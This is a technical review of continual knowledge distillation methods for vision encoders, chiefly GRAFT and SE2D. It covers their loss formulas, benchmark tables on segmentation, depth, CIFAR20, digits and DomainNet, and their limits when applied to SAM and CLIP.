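Suppose the teacher's similarities to three captions are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the student's are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. If the temperatures are equal, the two models give the same probabilities and the loss is zero, even though their embeddings differ. A loss on the embeddings would force the student to change, which could disturb features that the older tasks need.

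### What happens when SigLIP 2 arrives

Zhao and colleagues tested these parts on a student that first learned from DINOv2 alone and then from SigLIP 2. ImageNet accuracy measures what the student gained from SigLIP 2, while ADE20K segmentation and depth estimation measure how much it retained from DINOv2. Lower depth error is better, and the shares of loss recovered account for this.

| Method | ImageNet | Segmentation | Share recovered | Depth error | Share recovered |
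|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SigLIP 2 | – | 45.5 | – | 0.425 | – |
| Direct distillation | 82.6 | 35.4 | – | 0.584 | – |
| EWC | 77.1 | 40.2 | 48% | 0.508 | 48% |
| LP-FT | 78.0 | 40.5 | 50% | 0.442 | 89% |
| Frozen copy only | 77.4 | 40.6 | 51% | 0.489 | 60% |
| With readout tokens | 80.1 | 43.6 | 81% | 0.455 | 81% |
| Full GRAFT | 81.2 | 46.0 | 105% | 0.450 | 84% |

Direct distillation teaches the student SigLIP 2's skill best but lowers its segmentation score by 10.1 points. GRAFT prevents this loss completely and scores only 1.4 points lower on ImageNet than direct distillation. It recovers only 84% of the loss in depth estimation, measured against the original depth error of 0.425 in this experiment. The paper's main results put the original error at 0.420, which would reduce the recovery to 82%.

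LP-FT, which trains the new head before the encoder, protects depth estimation slightly better than GRAFT, but it recovers only half of the lost segmentation performance. Measuring depth alone would wrongly suggest that LP-FT is the better method.

The frozen copy accounts for only about half of the recovery in segmentation. Alone, it does slightly better than EWC on all three tests and about as well as LP-FT on segmentation, so most of GRAFT's segmentation lead over both comes from the readout tokens and the relational loss. These additions also improve the new skill, as one would expect if the old and new teachers had been competing for the same features. Zhao and colleagues added the parts in only one order, so the effect of the relational loss without separate tokens is unknown.

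LoRA kept segmentation at 45.7 simply because the team removed the LoRA correction before testing the old skills, which restores the original encoder. With the correction in place, the model reached 76.2% on ImageNet. This is sensible if a program can switch between two versions of the encoder, but it does not give one encoder both skills at once.

The experiment may also be easier than many real cases. Zhao and colleagues list the same image collections for general visual understanding and for vision-language training, so the frozen copy supervises the student on images much like those from which it learned DINOv2's features. A new teacher with quite different images would be a harder test of whether the copy can replace the old teacher.

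### Drift over several teachers

In a longer experiment, Zhao and colleagues started with DINOv2 and added three teachers in turn: Multi-HMR, which reconstructs the poses and shapes of human bodies; MASt3R, which estimates 3D geometry from two views; and finally SigLIP 2.

| Latest teacher | Segmentation | Depth error | Pose error | 3D geometry | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 45.5 | 0.420 | – | – | – |
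| Multi-HMR | 45.5 | 0.429 | 70.8 | – | – |
| MASt3R | 45.7 | 0.433 | 75.6 | 84.2 | – |
| SigLIP 2 | 46.0 | 0.441 | 78.1 | 81.8 | 81.2 |

Segmentation did not get worse. Pose error rose by 10%, from 70.8 to 78.1, over two further teachers, and depth error rose by 5% over three. The student still detected people as reliably as before, so the drift affected the precision of the poses. No addition caused a collapse, but depth got slightly worse each time, and three additions are too few to show whether the drift would level off. The paper does not include a run of the same sequence without protection, so the share of loss recovered cannot be computed.

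A second comparison is less favourable to GRAFT. Zhao and colleagues built their main model by adding only SigLIP 2 to DUNE, an existing encoder jointly distilled from DINOv2, Multi-HMR and MASt3R. DUNE has a reported pose error of 56.0 and depth error of 0.358, while the GRAFT model has 75.3 and 0.437. Taken at face value, adding one teacher raised the pose error by 34% and the depth error by 22%, although segmentation improved from 45.6 to 46.0. Some of this could come from differences in how the two models were fine-tuned for each test. Zhao and colleagues warn that the table is not a controlled ranking, and DUNE's score for 3D geometry involved data that is not public. The gap is still large enough to cast doubt on how well GRAFT preserves precise skills.

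The best comparison would have been with a student trained jointly on the same four teachers and the same images. Without one, it is unclear how much accuracy a developer loses by adding teachers one at a time.

GRAFT's main results measure the retention of old skills and the learning of new ones, not robustness to changed inputs. The pose test, for example, uses BEDLAM, a set of computer-generated people which is also in the training data. The appendix adds one test in which the model must work out a camera's position from its photograph and a single reference photograph of the place. GRAFT scores 60.9 on the stricter of two overall measures, against 81.7 for MASt3R and 57.2 for the next best method. The two photographs differ in viewpoint, but that is part of the task, and the paper reports no scores for the same scenes in fog, at night or with a noisy camera.

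## Learning from successive teachers trained on different kinds of images

GRAFT uses a frozen copy of the previous student to preserve old skills, and its training images cover the fields of all its teachers. Developers often lack such images, as they do for CLIP. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case where the student must become accurate on kinds of images missing from its training data. They found that training on images unfamiliar to every teacher can give the student a good part of the missing knowledge, but training with later teachers then erases much of it.

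### Shared, private and outside images

All the teachers in a sequence sort images into the same classes, but they learned these classes from different kinds of images, or domains. Each teacher trained on one domain shared by all the teachers and one of its own. The student gets unlabelled images from the shared domain and, in some experiments, images from a domain that no teacher trained on. It never gets images from the teachers' own domains, and each teacher becomes unavailable when the next one arrives. The aim is for the student to be accurate in every domain that any teacher trained on.

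| Benchmark | Classes | Shared domain | Teachers' own domains | Outside images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR20 | 20 | one set of subclasses | three other sets | a fifth set |
| Digits | 10 | MNIST | SVHN, MNIST-M, USPS | KMNIST |
| DomainNet | 345 | clip art | infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs | sketches |

CIFAR20 groups the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones with five subclasses each. "Large carnivores", for example, consists of bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. Each domain contains one subclass from every broad class. A teacher might therefore have learned about large carnivores from bears and tigers, while the student sees only bears and must still classify tigers correctly. The other two benchmarks change the style of the images. SVHN consists of house numbers in street photographs, MNIST-M of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and KMNIST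 of handwritten Japanese characters.

On CIFAR20 and DomainNet, the teachers and the student are all ViT-B/16 networks. On the digits they are all ViT-tiny, a much smaller network. Every model starts from pretrained weights. The teachers then train for 50 epochs and the student for three.

Michel and colleagues present continual distillation as a new problem, although *Ex Model Continual Learning From a Stream of Trained Models* (2022) had already trained a student from a series of expert models, using either synthetic or unrelated images. Their study adds separate measurements of what the student learns, and then forgets, about domains missing from its own training data.

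### How unfamiliar images transmit a teacher's knowledge

In a CIFAR20 experiment with one pass through the images, the first teacher was over 95% accurate in its own domain. A student that copied the teacher's outputs on shared images alone was 37.8% accurate in that domain. Adding the outside images raised the student's accuracy to 77.2%, although neither set of images shows any of the domain's subclasses.

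The likely reason is that the teacher's probabilities give the student more information on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. On a familiar image, the teacher assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so the student learns little more than it would from a label. On an unfamiliar image, the teacher spreads the probability over several classes, in a way that depends on which features it associates with each class. Suppose a teacher trained on tigers gives "large carnivores" some extra probability when the picture shows a striped bee. To match that output, the student has to treat stripes as weak evidence for a large carnivore, which later helps it with tigers. Michel and colleagues also point to the teacher's uncertainty, but as an intuition they did not test directly.

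*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* had already shown this effect in 2015. A student learned from a teacher's outputs on a set of handwritten digits with every 3 removed. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 996 after the researchers added a constant to its score for that class. They chose the constant using the test set, so the second figure is somewhat optimistic.

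Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, treat distillation as a sampling problem. The student has to reproduce how the teacher divides all possible images into classes, so the training images must cover every class. They trained a small network on MNIST digits and distilled it into an identical one without using any digits. When the training images were abstract patterns from a graphics program, which fell into all ten of the teacher's classes, the student classified 92.9% of real digits correctly. It scored 38.8% when trained on everyday photographs, which fell into only some of the classes.

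Shared starting weights could also explain the transfer. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which teacher and student start as the same network, and the student trains on random noise to copy teacher outputs unrelated to the teacher's task. The ViT-B models in the CIFAR20 experiments may also start from the same pretrained weights, but the transfer does not depend on this. Michel and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ViT-tiny student, which cannot have the same weights as a ViT-B teacher. Outside images raised its average accuracy under plain distillation by 9.7 points, compared with 9.4 for the ViT-B student.

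Pretraining probably helps in a different way. The distillation images contain no tigers, but the student's pretraining images may have contained many, so it may only have to learn which class tigers belong to. A network that started from random weights might gain less.

The student also learned more when a larger share of its images came from outside. With 30,000 training images, it reached 68% and 73% in two unseen domains when a third came from outside, and 84% and 85% when two thirds did. The comparison is not exact, because the teachers in the one-third case had trained on three domains instead of two.

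### How later teachers erase it

A student that learns from a teacher on outside images picks up the teacher's gaps as well as its knowledge. In the short CIFAR20 experiment, the student's accuracy in the first teacher's domain fell from 77.2% to 43.3% after it trained with the second teacher, which had never learned that domain. In the invented example, the second teacher assigns no extra probability to large carnivores for images of striped bees, so a student that copies its outputs stops treating stripes as evidence for that class. Accuracy in the shared domain hardly changes, because every teacher is accurate there.

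On the digits, this damage outweighed the benefit. With outside images, the student's accuracy on house numbers rose to about 72% and then fell to 31.5% by the end of the sequence. Without outside images, it finished at 35.8%.

### SE2D

The remedy that Michel and colleagues propose is Self External Data Distillation (SE2D), which adds a frozen copy of the previous student as a second teacher, but only on the outside images. With S_t for the current student, S_{t−1} for the previous one, T_t for the new teacher, D_i for the shared images and D_e for the outside images, the loss is

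$$L=L_{\text{KD}}(S_t,T_t;\,D_i\cup D_e)+L_{\text{KD}}(S_t,S_{t-1};\,D_e)$$

Each term is a KL divergence between softened probabilities. For a student S copying a model M on images D,

$$L_{\text{KD}}(S,M;D)=\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_M(x)}{\tau}\right)\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_S(x)}{\tau}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here z stands for a model's class scores before the softmax, and the temperature τ is 10. If a teacher's scores for three classes are 10, 2 and 0, the ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of more than 99.9%. With τ = 10, the probabilities are 55%, 25% and 20%, so the order of the less likely classes noticeably affects the loss. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients at a high temperature.

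Ordinary self-distillation applies the second term to the shared images as well. SE2D leaves them out of this term because the student's knowledge of the shared domain is already stable, while its outputs on outside images contain most of what it has learned about the unseen domains.

When the two teachers disagree about an outside image, the loss is lowest if the student outputs the average of their softened probabilities. If the previous student gives a class 0.3 and the new teacher gives it 0.1, the best output is 0.2. If every student matched this average exactly, the first teacher's influence would halve with each later teacher, falling to a quarter after three teachers and 1/512 after ten. Real students don't fit their targets exactly, and the experiments, which stop at three or four teachers, don't show whether old knowledge fades this fast.

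### How much of the gap SE2D closes

The table gives final accuracy averaged over the shared domain and all the teachers' own domains. The last row measures how far SE2D moves from plain distillation without outside images towards the best teacher in each domain, a reference that no single teacher reaches.

| Method | CIFAR20 | Digits | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation, shared images only | 61.94 | 73.40 | 44.78 |
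| Plain distillation with outside images | 71.36 | 71.75 | 45.17 |
| Self-distillation, shared images only | 57.82 | 73.87 | 47.31 |
| Self-distillation with outside images | 74.93 | 85.58 | 48.76 |
| SE2D | 76.17 | 87.00 | 48.01 |
| Best teachers | 96.5 | 98.77 | 64.39 |
| Share of gap closed by SE2D | 41% | 54% | 16% |

Most of SE2D's gain comes from combining self-distillation with outside images. On the digits, outside images alone lower the average by 1.7 points and self-distillation alone raises it by 0.5, but together they raise it by 12.2. Restricting self-distillation to the outside images, which is new in SE2D, adds another 1.4 points on the digits and 1.2 on CIFAR20. With the ViT-tiny student on CIFAR20, it adds only 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs.

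On DomainNet, ordinary self-distillation does better than SE2D and closes 20% of the gap. It closes 13% without outside images, so those images contribute little. Michel and colleagues also tried three easier or rearranged versions of DomainNet, and ordinary self-distillation again did better in all three. Its lead was largest, at 5.0 points, when the outside images were quick drawings.

The scores for each CIFAR20 domain show what SE2D gives up in exchange for remembering more:

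| Method | Shared domain | First teacher's own | Second teacher's own | Third teacher's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, shared images only | 98.1 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 54.9 |
| Plain with outside images | 97.1 | 48.6 | 55.1 | 84.8 |
| Self-distillation with outside images | 97.7 | 61.2 | 64.2 | 76.6 |
| SE2D | 97.5 | 70.7 | 62.9 | 73.7 |
| Best teachers | 97.8 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 95.8 |

Compared with plain distillation on the same images, SE2D scores 22 points higher in the oldest unseen domain and 11 points lower in the newest. A student can also forget less because it learned less. In the appendix's measurements of forgetting, the student trained with plain distillation reached about 85% in the second teacher's domain, then fell to 55% after learning from the third teacher. With SE2D, it reached only about 67% and fell to 63%.

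These tests come closer to measuring robustness than most tests in continual learning, because the student faces kinds of images it did not train on. But each of those kinds was already familiar to at least one teacher. The scores therefore measure how much of the teachers' knowledge reaches the student, not how the student would handle a shift that was new to its teachers as well.

### Which outside images work

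SE2D's advantage on CIFAR20 depends on how closely the outside images resemble the teachers' training images. With the fifth set of CIFAR-100 subclasses, SE2D closes 41% of the gap. With bird photographs from CUB, it averages 68.56% and closes 19%. With MNIST digits, it averages 57.25%, which is 4.7 points below plain distillation without outside images.

The MNIST results vary by about 9 points between runs, so they are only weak evidence that digits do harm, but they show no sign of a benefit. Every other method that Michel and colleagues tried also had a lower average with MNIST than without outside images. An earlier version of the study, *Exploring Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, concluded that even data unrelated to a teacher's training could transfer its knowledge effectively. The later results support this only for images that are not too remote.

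Part of the failure may come from how the student was trained. When Frank and Davis distilled a CIFAR-10 classifier using abstract patterns, the student reached 31.8% on real photographs if they left the patterns unaltered, and 94.0% if they heavily distorted and blended them. They also trained the student for 400 epochs and chose patterns that covered the teacher's classes evenly. In the continual learning experiments, the student trained for only three epochs, on images altered only by horizontal flips. Stronger alterations might make MNIST digits more useful, though nobody has tried this with SE2D.

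Coverage matters even for real photographs. When Frank and Davis distilled the CIFAR-10 classifier using pictures of aircraft, the student scored 11.4%, where guessing gives 10%. They then altered the pictures slightly, as in an adversarial attack, so that they fell on either side of the boundaries between the teacher's classes. This raised the score to 88.1%.

A developer can look for such problems before training, using only the teacher. For example, they can count how often the teacher ranks each class first. In Frank and Davis's experiments, the best datasets gave nearly equal counts. Michel and colleagues suggest examining the entropy of the teacher's outputs, which is low when one class gets almost all the probability and high when many classes share it. The entropies cluster around particular values for closely related images and spread out more evenly for unrelated ones. In their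 experiments, the entropies also varied widely between DomainNet's styles, which may partly explain the weak results there.

For CLIP, the choice of images seems to matter less when the aim is only to preserve existing knowledge. In a ZSCL experiment, Zheng and colleagues cut the number of ImageNet classes among the reference images from 1,000 to one, and the share of the Transfer loss that distillation recovered fell from 49% to 34%. With only photographs of flowers, it was 41%. The student starts as a copy of CLIP, so it doesn't have to learn anything new from these images.

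### Applying the results to SAM and CLIP

SE2D helped little in the one experiment with CLIP. Michel and colleagues repeated the DomainNet test with teachers based on CLIP ViT-L/14, which averaged 76.23% across their best domains. SE2D reached 46.83%, below plain distillation with outside images (47.05%) and ordinary self-distillation (47.69%). Plain distillation without outside images reached 44.69%, so SE2D closed only 7% of the gap to the teachers. It beat plain distillation on infographics, paintings and photographs, but did much worse on quick drawings (29.2% against 42.8%).

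This result also weakens one explanation for SE2D's poor results on DomainNet. Michel and colleagues mainly blame the quality of the original teachers, the best of which scored only 35.8% on infographics. The CLIP teachers were much better, yet SE2D did slightly worse. Michel and colleagues also mention the large differences between the styles, which seem a more likely cause.

Strong teachers may also be harder to copy using unfamiliar images. Frank and Davis replaced a ResNet-50 teacher with a more accurate network on a set of 200 classes. A student trained on the teacher's original images improved from 67.1% to 77.1%, but one trained on abstract patterns fell from 56.9% to 37.5%. Longer training helped in similar cases, so the second student may have needed more training.

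SE2D also needs every teacher to output probabilities for the same list of classes. CLIP could do this with a fixed set of texts, but SAM produces masks without class labels. Zhao and colleagues raise the same objection to using SE2D with GRAFT's teachers, whose outputs have no common format. A version for SAM might match masks for a fixed set of prompts, but that would be a new, untested method.

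Outside images are also hard to find for models trained as broadly as these. Michel and colleagues suggest private pictures, synthetic pictures, or pictures posted online after a model's training ended. But a new photograph of a dog is still a familiar kind of image, and CLIP has probably seen many sketches, which the DomainNet test used as outside images.

DUNE, the jointly distilled encoder on which GRAFT's main model builds, provides more encouraging evidence. *DUNE* (Sarıyıldız, de Jorge and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of sharing images among the encoder's three teachers. When each teacher supervised the student only on images from its own field, the student scored 41.6 mIoU on ADE20K segmentation, with a depth error of 0.426. When every teacher supervised it on all the images, segmentation rose to 44.9 mIoU and depth error fell to 0.377, while the 3D and pose results improved slightly.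 The teachers' outputs were therefore useful even on images outside their fields, although this student was also trained on images from every field.

Sarıyıldız and colleagues also note that SAM, CLIP and DINOv2 all learned from broadly similar web images, and that ImageNet has been enough to distil such models for common tasks. If so, a student that learned from SAM and then CLIP would have fewer unseen domains to handle than the students in these benchmarks. It could still forget SAM's skill while learning CLIP's, and GRAFT is a closer test of that problem than these benchmarks are.

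The transfer also carries a security risk. A student can learn things that are not in its training images, so inspecting those images would not reveal everything it might learn. Michel and colleagues warn that a teacher could pass on unwanted knowledge or hidden biases this way.
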